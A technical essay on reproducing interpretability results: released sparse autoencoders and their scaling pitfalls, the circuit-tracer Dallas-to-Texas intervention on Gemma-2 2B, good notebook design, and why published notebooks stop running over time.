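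SAELens also advises turning off the weight processing that TransformerLens's older loading function applies by default, because it may break an SAE. The transcoders in the first Gemma Scope are an exception because they need one of the processing steps, and the paper includes the code that applies it.

A scaling mistake is usually easy to see. DeepMind divides activations by a constant $C$ before training so that every layer's activations have a similar size, then multiplies the thresholds and biases by $C$ afterwards so that users can feed in unscaled activations. If a team skipped the multiplication and didn't mention $C$, a user's scores might be 100 times too high, and thousands of features would pass their thresholds instead of 80. If a user divided by $C$ when the team had already corrected for it, almost nothing would pass. L0 would be near 0 and the FVU near 1, because the reconstruction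 would be little more than the bias. With a TopK SAE, L0 stays near $k$ even if the input is badly scaled, so the FVU is the better check.

OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each token's activation by a different amount, so the user has to repeat the rescaling on every token and can't correct for it with a single constant.

Choosing the wrong layer is harder to notice. A layer only adds to the residual stream, so the activations after layers 12 and 13 are similar, and many features will still respond to roughly the right texts. The FVU will be too high, but the user can only recognise this if they know the correct value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives values for 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. An SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a labelled L0 of 82 had a measured L0 of 81.5 and an FVU of 0.21. Another, labelled 107, had a measured L0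 of 118, so differences of about 10% may be due to the text, but an FVU of 0.6 would need another explanation.

A correctly loaded SAE sometimes fails these checks. Delisle and Tan ran an SAE from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope on layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and got an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. The FVU fell to 0.24 when they left out the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the usual size. These were probably nearly all the first tokens of their passages, since the test used passages of up to 128 tokens and one token in 128 is 0.8%.

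*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that extremely large activations, which occurred most often at first tokens, were removed from the training data. But the developers did not publish the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. At layer 7 the choice made no difference. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs gave an FVU of 0.28, while the highest removed nothing and gave 0.07. The 0.07 is misleading because a few huge activations that the SAE reconstructs well dominate the average. Including the cutoff in the release would have settled which tokens to count.

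### Other releases, and who reuses them

Several other groups have released large sets. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, compares five of them:

| Release | Models | Places covered in each layer | Main training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Public |
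| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP; some transcoders | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

Outsiders can use a released SAE even if its training text is private, but they can retrain it under the same conditions only if the text is public and they can afford the training.

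Individuals also release SAEs. Neuronpedia includes Andy Arditi's SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Chanin's for Gemma 4. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by the Hugging Face user dams2005, provides a set for a reasoning model. The files are ready to use with SAELens, and the training code is public.

In May 2026, Neuronpedia added a different kind of released model, the natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of language models trained together. One turns an activation into English, and the other tries to turn the English back into the activation. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a hosted version for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a notebook and a link to Anthropic's open library for training more. The output is much easier to read than a list of features, but Lin and Chanin warn that it can be made up. The screen shows no equivalent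 of the FVU to alert readers when a fluent description is false.

It is harder to say how much people reuse these weights. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 in its background section. When a chatbot started mixing Chinese into its English replies, the Qwen Team used its own SAEs to find a highly active feature for Chinese. Suppressing that feature removed the Chinese from the replies.

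Delisle and Tan's paper is the most convincing example, because they used released weights to find a problem that nobody could have found with a collection of interactive articles. They tested SAEs from several organisations without training any themselves, and showed that standard accuracy figures can hide large errors.

### Whether the features are worth sharing

Two SAEs trained on the same model and text can learn quite different features. According to Delisle and Tan, an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features in SAEs for Llama-3-8B recurred in a second run with different random starting values. Researchers count feature $j$ as shared if its direction $d_j$ is close to that of some feature in the other SAE:

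$$\max_{\ell}\,\cos\left(d_j, d'_\ell\right) \geq 0.7.$$

Delisle and Tan found higher overall rates, between 44% and 68%, but the features that mattered most were often the least stable. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

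Their explanation involves the same huge activations that distorted the Qwen-Scope figures. In some models, these put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can build that direction from many combinations of features, and each run finds a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, compared with 4% to 39.5% otherwise. Users of an already released SAE can get a similar benefit by ignoring the 1% to 4% of features that point partly along that direction.

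This instability makes released weights more necessary for a re-run, but it also limits what a successful re-run can establish. Everyone who downloads the legal-text SAE will find feature 5,943, even if no other training run would have produced it. For some settings, Gemma Scope 2 includes extra SAEs trained from different random starting values, so an author who uses one of those settings can look for a counterpart to a feature in minutes. Even if there is no counterpart, the model may still represent legal text. Gerasimov and colleagues, whom Delisle and Tan cite, found that groups of features often span much the same space in different runs even when the individual features differ.

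Accuracy measures can't show whether two SAEs have learned the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss and another, with a training budget 100 times as large, recovered 98.9%. According to the paper's subtitle, similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

A feature with a sensible label may also reflect nothing the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that common automatic scores can't separate a trained model from one with random weights. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an SAE could learn a feature for "hereby" that has a clear label and tells us nothing about the model's abilities. An author can answer this objection by running the same analysis on a randomised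 copy of the model, or by showing that the feature affects the model's output. Readers can run the second test with the released weights, but they would need to train a new SAE for the first.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google DeepMind team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although it still hopes that the weights will be useful. McDougall and colleagues are less excited about new SAE designs than about using existing SAEs to debug strange behaviour in models. The risk is that nobody will fund the next full set. Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 suggest that volunteers and small groups will fill part of the gap, but they probably can't cover every layer of a large model. Existing notebooks should keep working for now, as Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation says that the 2024 weights remain available.

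### Feature browsers for closed models

A company that won't release its model can still publish a feature browser, a website where readers look up features and see the texts that activated them. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs trained on proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on, and cite Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet as an example.

Like other interactive figures, a feature browser lets readers judge a label only against the examples provided. With released weights for an open model, they can also calculate the FVU and L0, suppress the feature, or train a second SAE to see if the feature recurs.

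Publishing the SAE's weights alone would add little, because the SAE takes activations as input and only someone with access to the closed model can produce them. Outsiders could compare the features' directions with each other, but they couldn't find out which sentences activate the features.

A feature browser for a closed model lets people see features from a more capable model than they could otherwise study, which helps them form hypotheses. They can then use Gemma Scope 2 to look for similar features in Gemma 3. If they find one, they know the phenomenon is not unique to the closed model. If they don't, the original claim may still be true, because the two models differ in size and training. In either case, nobody outside the company has checked the original feature.

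## Writing a demonstration notebook that a stranger can run

Outsiders can't look for the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can look for similar ones in an open model. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for doing this. The library computes an attribution graph for a prompt, displays it in the interface from Anthropic's articles, and lets the user change features and run the model again. The paper repeats the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B.

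The paper replicates the original article's work on a new model, and two of the paper's four authors also worked on that article. A stranger who runs the library's notebook unchanged is doing a re-run rather than a replication.

### Three ways to run the same analysis

Hanna and colleagues offer the library through three channels and name a kind of user for each:

| Channel | Intended user | Models in 2025 | Hardware |
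|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | End users who don't want to run Python | Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B | A browser |
| Google Colab | People trying out the library | Gemma-2 2B | Colab's free GPU |
| Local installation | Most advanced users | Up to 14 billion parameters | A GPU with at least 15 gigabytes, or up to 40 for larger models |

Neuronpedia, the easiest channel, also shows a label for each feature, whereas people who run the library themselves have to work out what the features mean.

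Anthropic suggested using Neuronpedia to get started and the code for research. The demonstration notebook contains some fully analysed examples and some graphs that nobody had analysed yet, which readers could try. The *circuit-tracer* package page now lists seven notebooks. One is a complete tutorial that replicates findings from the original article and runs on a free Colab GPU. Most of the others cover a single task, such as computing a graph or intervening on features, so readers can skip what they don't need.

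### The Dallas analysis, step by step

The user first loads the model with its transcoders and computes a graph:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
graph = attribute(model=model, prompt=prompt)
```

The short name "gemma" stands for the Gemma Scope transcoders, one for each of the model's 26 layers. The library runs the prompt, picks out the most likely next tokens (at most ten), and calculates how much each active feature contributed directly to later features and to those tokens. It holds the model's attention patterns fixed to make this calculation exact, so the graph can include a path from Dallas to Texas but can't show why the model attended to Dallas. The graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders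 failed to reproduce.

The raw graph is too dense to read, so the user prunes it. The library ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then prunes the arrows in a similar way. The link to the published Dallas graph sets the threshold at 60%, which makes the graph easier to read but leaves more out.

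Hanna and colleagues labelled the features by hand, reading the texts that activate each one, and grouped features that seemed to do the same job. The Texas group in the published graph has six features in layers 4 to 20, all active on the word "Dallas". The group for naming capital cities includes the feature that Lin's labelling method renamed "cities". Anyone relying on that feature's old label would probably have left it out of the group.

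The finished diagram, with 21 features in five groups, is easy to follow but leaves out most of the computation. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculate that these features carry about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

Hanna and colleagues then repeated the process with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. Finally, they went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They applied these changes in layers 16 to 21, which are late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

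| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | At most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | At most 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

Sacramento became at least eight times as likely, and Austin fell to a fifth of its earlier probability. The rise of "San" is harder to interpret because it could begin San Francisco or San Antonio. The probability of "not" stayed the same, which suggests the intervention was fairly specific. If it had simply damaged the model, the probabilities of unrelated words would probably have changed too.

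### What runnable code settles

Someone repeating the experiment from the paper alone can't tell which prompt produced the 0.441. The text gives the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart of probabilities gives it as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The two are unlikely to give exactly the same probabilities, because small changes in wording matter. When Birardi and Paulo used the first wording without "Fact:" on the same model, Austin's probability was 0.301.

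The wording also affects the intervention, because the library identifies each token by its position. In the text's prompt, Dallas is at position 9, counting the start marker as 0. In the chart's prompt, Dallas is at position 6, and position 9 is "capital". If each word is one token, both prompts have the same number of tokens, so code written for one would run on the other without an error and change the wrong word.

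The tokens Neuronpedia lists for the published graph match the wording in the text, but they don't show which prompt the probabilities came from. A reader could find out by running Gemma on both prompts and checking which one gives "Austin" a probability of 0.441. This takes a few seconds once the model has loaded.

Hanna and colleagues write that they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, but the same Neuronpedia page shows the Gemma Scope transcoders, which have 16,384 features per layer. They may have run the analysis with both sets. If Texas features appeared in both, the finding would be more convincing. But the same number refers to a different feature in each set, so a reader who loaded the cross-layer transcoders and copied the numbers from the linked graph would be intervening on unrelated features.

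The phrase "10 times their original value" is also ambiguous. The California features are presumably inactive on the Dallas prompt, and ten times zero is zero, so "original" must mean their value on the Oakland prompt. Most readers will work this out, but the code needs an actual number. It also has to specify the type of intervention. The Dallas experiment used constrained patching, which holds activations before a chosen layer at fixed values. The library's default lets a change spread from layer to layer, so code that relies on it would run a different experiment.

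Most papers misstate or leave out some of the choices behind their results. A program can't run until somebody has made all of those choices, so a reader can look them up in the notebook. But they only show what the authors did if the notebook produced the published figure. The best evidence for that is saved output with the same numbers as the paper.

Authors should also name the exact software and weights they used. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which builds on circuit-tracer, specifies version 0.4.1 from a copy maintained by Decode Research, and the cross-layer transcoders with 426,000 features. Naming only the library would have been much less helpful, because the package page describes version 0.5.0 from a different copy.

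### Design choices

A free Colab machine has about 12.7 gigabytes of RAM and a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Gemma-2 2B fits easily, but its transcoders can be far larger than the model, so the library leaves part of them on disk until that part is needed.

Even so, the choice of transcoders matters a great deal. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has one direction for reading and a separate direction for each layer it writes to. In a 26-layer model, a feature writes to 13.5 layers on average, and each direction is a list of 2,304 numbers. A set with 2.5 million features therefore contains about

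$$2{,}500{,}000 \times (1 + 13.5) \times 2{,}304 \approx 84 \text{ billion}$$

numbers, or roughly 170 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The Gemma Scope set needs about 4 gigabytes. Hanna and colleagues' larger set may well give better graphs, but few strangers will wait for that download, and it probably wouldn't fit on a free machine's disk.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to whether a notebook will run. According to the *circuit-tracer* page, the notebook for Llama 3.2 1B needs a local GPU, even though the model is less than half the size of Gemma-2 2B. An author therefore has to test the notebook on the free machine. They should preferably use a new account, because their own may already have permission to download Gemma.

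The slowest step in the Dallas analysis is a person reading features. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours for the overall picture. Nobody will do that in a demonstration, so one of the library's notebooks comes with graphs that its authors have already labelled. This is sensible, but readers then start from the authors' interpretation. The notebook should link to the six Texas features so that readers can judge the label. It should also keep the code that computed the graph, switched off by default, so that they can run it and compare the result with the saved file.

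Many people will read the notebook without running it, on GitHub or on a phone. The author should save the outputs in the file, including the probabilities before and after the intervention. People who do run it can then see straight away if their numbers differ. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* is available as a web page with tips for reading it. Its setup code comes under the note "No need to read", so beginners can skip the installation commands.

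Readers also need an obvious place to start experimenting. The Dallas notebook could put everything they might want to change in one cell near the top:

```python
# Change any of these lines, then restart and run all cells.
prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
city = "Dallas"
texas_strength = -4
california_strength = 10
```

The rest of the code should search for the position of `city` instead of assuming it is 9. Otherwise, a reader who rewords the prompt will change the wrong token without realising it.

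Trying several strengths is a good first exercise, because −4 and 10 are large. Birardi and Paulo found that the effect of an intervention typically appears abruptly as the strength increases. The result is more convincing if Sacramento leads over a wide range of strengths than if it appears only at 10.

The author should write down what should happen before the cell that makes it happen. Lindsey and colleagues followed a similar rule, choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. For the Dallas case, the notebook could include a few tests that the claim might fail:

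| Test | Expected if the model uses a Texas step | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Texas features and add nothing | Austin falls, and other capitals rise | Austin hardly changes |
| Suppress six unrelated features equally hard | Austin stays first | Austin falls just as far |
| Add the California features to a prompt asking which state contains Dallas | "California" rises | "Sacramento" rises instead |

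The last test is the most informative. If the California features made the model output "Sacramento" whatever the question was, they would be directly promoting that answer, and the original swap would be weak evidence for an intermediate step.

### Hidden state and cells that run out of order

A notebook can show the wrong result even if every line of code is correct. Jupyter lets users run cells in any order, and the variables stay in memory between runs. Suppose the Dallas notebook has a cell that multiplies the Texas activations by −4 and stores the result under the same name:

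```python
texas = texas * -4
```

If a reader runs this cell twice, the activations become 16 times their original values, because −4 times −4 is 16. The intervention now strengthens Texas instead of suppressing it. The model will probably answer "Austin", and the reader may conclude that the replication has failed. The author can prevent this by giving the result a new name:

```python
suppressed_texas = texas * -4
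```

Running the new version ten times gives the same answer as running it once.

Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBook*, describe a similar mistake in an analysis of air pollution. A scientist multiplies sensor readings by 1.8 to calibrate them, then changes the number to 1.85 and reruns the cell. The second run multiplies the already calibrated readings, so they are 1.8 times what they should be, and the chart shows unhealthy air. Running the chart again doesn't help, because the data in memory are already wrong.

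Mistakes like this are easy to make. Freund and colleagues give a simple rule for safe reruns: a cell shouldn't overwrite anything that it has read or that a cell above it reads. They found 203 cells that broke this rule in 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. In at least 62% of these cases, rerunning cells changed a visible result. Interpretability notebooks may be better or worse, but people edit and rerun them in the same way. FlowBook, their Jupyter plug-in, enforces the rule automatically, and its AI agent repaired all 203 cells without human help.

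Deleted cells cause a different problem because, as *Plainbook* (2026) explains, their effects remain in memory. An author could delete the cell that defines the California features and keep working without noticing, but a stranger who runs the notebook will get an error at the first line that uses those features. Plainbook avoids this by always running cells from top to bottom, with each one starting from the state the previous cell left.

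Before running a notebook, readers can often spot a warning sign in the numbers Jupyter prints beside the cells, which show the order in which they last ran. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), gaps in these numbers can mean that the author reran or removed cells. A sequence of 1, 2, 3 is reassuring, but if the numbers run 4, 19, 7, the saved results may have come from a sequence of runs that nobody can reconstruct.

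The simplest remedy is to restart the notebook and run all the cells in order before publishing. Some of the scientists in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) did this to check their work. Others sometimes forgot to rerun a cell after editing it. They also found it hard to compare versions, because each new output replaced the old one. The Dallas notebook should therefore keep the original and changed probabilities under separate names and print them side by side.

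### Chosen examples

A notebook can also run without errors and still mislead readers, because its author chose an example that works. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and a biased sample. The Dallas notebook starts from one of those successes, so re-running it would not show how often other prompts work.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), by other researchers, covers 100 questions of the same type as the Dallas example, half about US states and half about countries. An automated method found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of the graphs. It missed features that were present in two others, and the last graph had none. Strengthening the groups made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. This is good evidence that the Dallas example is typical.

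Birardi and Paulo ran the swap on Gemma-2 2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. The model named the new state's capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features from the same layers. The success rate is somewhat generous because they tried seven combinations of features for each pair and adjusted the strength if the first attempt failed, although they allowed similar retries with the random features. Some combinations also changed features for the city or the capital, so a successful swap doesn't always show that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

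Some states hardly worked as replacements, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the model was already unlikely to name those states' capitals. The method also did much worse on some other subjects. It succeeded on 77.8% of swaps between books' authors, but only 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. A notebook that used a famous painting as its example could have given a very different impression of the technique.

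The second example in Hanna and colleagues' paper has a related weakness. They gave Gemma the beginning of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and suppressed its Spanish features. The output switched to English, but it also named the Boston Celtics as Jordan's team. The paper shows one sampled continuation from each condition, and another sample might have named a different team or stayed in Spanish. A notebook could show twenty samples from each condition and take only a little longer to run.

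For the Dallas notebook, a table of results for twenty states would be enough to show readers roughly how reliable the swap is. The author should choose the states before seeing the results, or take the first twenty alphabetically, and should include the failures in the table.

### Code that runs but teaches nothing

A reader can run the whole Dallas notebook and learn very little. They press a button, wait a few minutes and see "Sacramento", which they already expected from the heading. They may not know which features the code changed or why the notebook uses Oakland.

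Research on interactive articles suggests that it helps to ask readers for a prediction. Before running the intervention, they could write down what they expect to happen if the code suppresses the "capital" features instead of the Texas ones. A reader who understands the diagram should expect the model to stop naming capitals but still treat the state as Texas. One who guesses "Sacramento" has probably missed the difference between the two groups of features.

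Authors should also say how thorough the notebook is. In one TransformerLens notebook, the author explores how a model completes sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to", warns that the analysis will "skimp on rigour", and refers readers to a research paper that studies the same behaviour carefully. The notebook is still useful because beginners can watch somebody form a hypothesis quickly, but without the warning they might think a few suggestive charts are enough to establish one.

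### What each reader learns

The original article covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that many people have used. It gives a fuller explanation, with a diagram of how the groups of features interact and a clear account of the shortcut that operates alongside the Texas step. It also includes more of the evidence connecting the steps. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Hanna and colleagues focus on the final answer in their short account, so they say less about whether the steps affect each other in the expected order.

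The notebook's readers learn about Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. They can see every setting, find how strong the intervention has to be, and run tests missing from the article. If the swap fails for Vermont, they can see that for themselves. Finding the same mechanism in two quite different models also makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke.

Many of the article's readers would gain little from the notebook. They wanted to know whether a language model can work through an intermediate step without writing it down, and the article answers that well in a few minutes. The notebook is more valuable to someone with a follow-up question. For example, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that swapping in places other than US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the mechanism. Readers can't test this with the article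 alone, but with the notebook they could look for features representing a Canadian province in Gemma and measure how much stronger the intervention has to be than for a US state.

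## Keeping notebooks running

A notebook that works when it is published can fail two years later because a library has changed, a file has moved or Colab has updated its machines. Several teams have measured how often other people can run published notebooks and found low success rates, although many of the failures have little to do with age.

### Audits of published notebooks

In an audit of more than 800,000 general-purpose notebooks, only 24% ran from start to finish, and 4% gave the same results as before. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* and say they would have expected better code from rigorous published research.

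Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested notebooks from biomedicine. In March 2023, they searched PubMed Central, an online library of biomedical papers, for papers that mentioned Jupyter and GitHub. A program then downloaded the notebooks and tried to run them without human help. Most notebooks dropped out along the way:

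| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found through the papers | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the packages they need in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All listed packages could still be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the saved ones | 879 |

The 879 successes are 8.5% of the notebooks that the program re-ran and 3.2% of those it found. The 3.2% figure understates reproducibility because it counts notebooks in other languages, which the program never tried to run. The 8.5% figure also understates it slightly, since a person can often correct a wrong file path in a minute. Among the notebooks that ran without an error, almost three quarters matched the original exactly.

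Kashiwa and colleagues collected the code behind every *Nature* paper from 2024, which gave them 518 repositories, and manually tested 19 notebooks from a random sample of these. For each notebook, they set up a clean environment, followed any instructions, and spent up to an hour trying to fix any remaining errors. Two notebooks gave the expected results. Fifteen failed, 11 because data files were missing and four because of faulty imports or incompatible packages. The researchers could not classify the other two, one of which was still running when the time ran out.

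Two out of 19 is 11%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. The team also stopped sampling once it found no new kinds of failure, which works better for cataloguing problems than for estimating a rate. The causes of the failures are more informative. For 11 notebooks, the missing data files were not in the repositories, and the papers did not link to them. Those notebooks had probably never worked on anyone else's computer, so decay was not their main problem.

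Many of the notebooks would also have been hard to understand. Across the corpus, 29% had no explanatory text cells, and the median notebook had 19 words of text, compared with 218 in an earlier sample of general notebooks from GitHub. In the 19 notebooks that the researchers examined closely, fewer than 10% of the text cells interpreted a result. The amount of explanation varied greatly with the notebook's purpose. Seven of the 19 were demonstrations for readers, and six of those introduced the notebook and explained the code in full paragraphs. The other 12 recorded their authors' own findings. Six had no text cells, five had only headings or a few brief sentences, and one was thoroughly documented.

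Simple repairs can get a fair number of broken files to run. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) ran about 9,000 files from a Harvard archive, all written in the statistical language R. At first, 74% crashed. After a program removed file paths that existed only on the author's computer, standardised the text encoding and installed missing libraries, the crash rate fell to 56%.

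Requiring identical results is also too strict for many purposes. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain and Koop, 2025) proposes scoring each output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original, and tests this on 15 notebooks. In a re-run of the Dallas experiment, Austin's probability may be 0.440 instead of 0.441 because two GPUs round differently, and few readers would call that a failure. The author can avoid disputes by stating how large a difference would matter.

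Interpretability demonstrations probably do better than the *Nature* notebooks when they are new. They usually download a public model and include their prompts in the code, so missing data should be less common. Their authors also expect strangers to run them. Kashiwa and colleagues excluded repositories that needed specialised hardware, which would have ruled out many notebooks that use a large model.

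However, these demonstrations may become outdated faster because they depend on young libraries that change often. The beginners' list *Useful starting code for interpretability* said it would probably stay reasonably up to date only until about late 2024.

### The notebooks that came with Distill's articles

When Olah and Satyanarayan announced the Lucid library and its Colab notebooks in March 2018, they promised readers "no setup required". Lucid eventually had notebooks for four Distill articles about image-recognition networks. All the notebooks ran on TensorFlow 1, an early version of Google's framework for building neural networks.

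Google later released TensorFlow 2, which was incompatible with much of the older code. According to Lucid's README, the volunteers who maintained the library did not support the new version, and Colab users had to add a line that switched back to the old one. That option ended in August 2022, when Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, according to Google Colab's *Release notes*.

For a few months, users could get around this by installing TensorFlow 1 themselves. Then Colab moved to Python 3.8, for which TensorFlow 1 has no release. In *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022* (2022), a user reports that a command that had worked before now failed, and that the oldest version available was 2.2.0. The original notebooks were meant to need no setup, but that lasted less than five years, and they now can't run on Colab without changes.

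ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the Lucid repository as archived, with its last update in February 2023. Other people have tried to keep the code alive. One modified copy of Lucid works with TensorFlow 2, but readers have to find it for themselves. Another project, Lucent, rewrote the library for PyTorch and recreated some of the notebooks. It then had the same trouble: the maintainer of a later copy of Lucent says that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works with Colab's default libraries.

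The articles have lasted better. In July 2026, Distill's website still served the text of both *Feature Visualization* (2017) and the 2018 article by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues. Sietzen, who worked on a more interactive interface to Lucid, notes that articles of this kind rely mostly on images made in advance. A browser can show these without TensorFlow or a GPU. Sietzen also points out that the images cover only selected points in a continuous range of settings, so a reader can't see what happens between them.

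One of the notebooks is still readable too. A website that displays notebooks without running them has a copy of the *Feature Visualization* notebook, including its saved output. The first line of code installs version 0.0.5 of Lucid, but the notebook doesn't specify a version of TensorFlow, the framework Lucid runs on, so that version could change.

### Old code on TransformerLens 3.0

A notebook that runs normally but gives different numbers is more dangerous than one that produces an error message, as Lucid notebooks do on Colab. In August 2025, Colab updated its preinstalled copy of Transformers from version 4.53.2 to 4.55.4. Version 4.54 contained the change to Llama and Qwen layers that Dumas reported. A notebook that relied on Colab's copy could therefore have started analysing only the first prompt in each batch without anyone editing it.

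TransformerLens 3.0 also changed some numbers, because its new loading function skips the adjustments that the old one made to a model's weights, such as centring the output weights.

To see what centring does, let $x$ be the normalised residual stream at the last token and $u_t$ the vector of output weights for word $t$. The word's logit is $x \cdot u_t$. Centring subtracts the average vector $\bar{u}$, taken over the whole vocabulary, from every $u_t$:

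$$\text{centred logit}_t = x \cdot (u_t - \bar{u}) = \text{logit}_t - x \cdot \bar{u}.$$

The last term is the same for every word, so it shifts every logit equally. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, and its logits are the sum of contributions from one attention module and one MLP. All the numbers are invented:

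| | Austin | Sacramento | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, uncentred | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| MLP, uncentred | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| **Logit, uncentred** | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Attention, centred | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| MLP, centred | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| **Logit, centred** | 3 | −1 | −2 |

Centring lowers all three logits by 7, so the model still gives Austin a probability of 97.6%. But a chart of each module's contribution to Austin would look quite different. The attention module seems to support the answer without centring, with a contribution of 2, but its contribution is −1 after centring. The centred value is more useful because raising all the words equally would have no effect, and the module raises "the" far more than it raises Austin.

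With or without centring, the attention module contributes 1 to the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento, and the MLP contributes 3. This change can therefore alter the contributions to a single word that a notebook reports, but not the logit differences.

The other important adjustment was folding, the merging of the normalisation weights into the output weights, and it can affect logit differences as well. Suppose a module writes the vector $(1, 1)$, and the output weights for Austin minus those for Sacramento are $(2, -1)$. If the notebook ignores the normalisation weights, the module seems to favour Austin by

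$$1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 1.$$

If the normalisation weights are 0.5 and 2, the correct calculation is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times (-1) = -1,$$

so the module actually favours Sacramento. The model itself always applies the normalisation weights, and its predictions are correct with either loader. Only the notebook's shortcut goes wrong.

An author who moves an old notebook to the new loader can restore the old processing with one extra line, which TransformerLens gives in its migration guide:

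```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The line has to run exactly once for each loaded model. It changes the weights in place, and TransformerLens warns users not to call it twice, which is easy to do by accident in a notebook. The documentation is also inconsistent about the old hook point names. The migration guide says they still work on the new loader, but another page says they become available only after this call.

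The old processing isn't right for every notebook. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a tool for reading a model's predictions at intermediate layers, switches folding off because the tool applies the final normalisation itself. Authors should therefore state in the notebook which processing their analysis assumes instead of relying on a default.

Checking that the model still predicts "Austin" would not reveal either problem, so the author needs to compare at least one contribution with its value under the old loader.

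Larson intends to support the old loading function throughout version 3 and remove it in the next major version, possibly along with the old hook names. The change will most affect notebooks that always install the newest version. An early TransformerLens demonstration did this by installing the library directly from GitHub, even though it included a warning that the library had already changed its name and broken some older code.

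### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to specify the exact version of every package, including the ones that other packages install automatically. But this only works while Python can still install those versions. Colab upgraded to a newer version of Python five times between December 2022 and August 2025, and each upgrade could make some old packages impossible to install, as happened with TensorFlow 1.

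Colab now lets authors pin a notebook's whole software environment. In *Google Colab Adds More Back to School Improvements!*, Shumway and Cuff (2025) announced a menu for choosing a past version of Colab's software, such as the one from July 2025, and recommended it for researchers who need verifiable results. According to Google Colab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each version is available for only a year after its release, and connecting to one takes two or three minutes instead of a few seconds. A year is long enough for a university course or a round of peer review, but someone who reads the paper three years later will need another way to recreate the environment.

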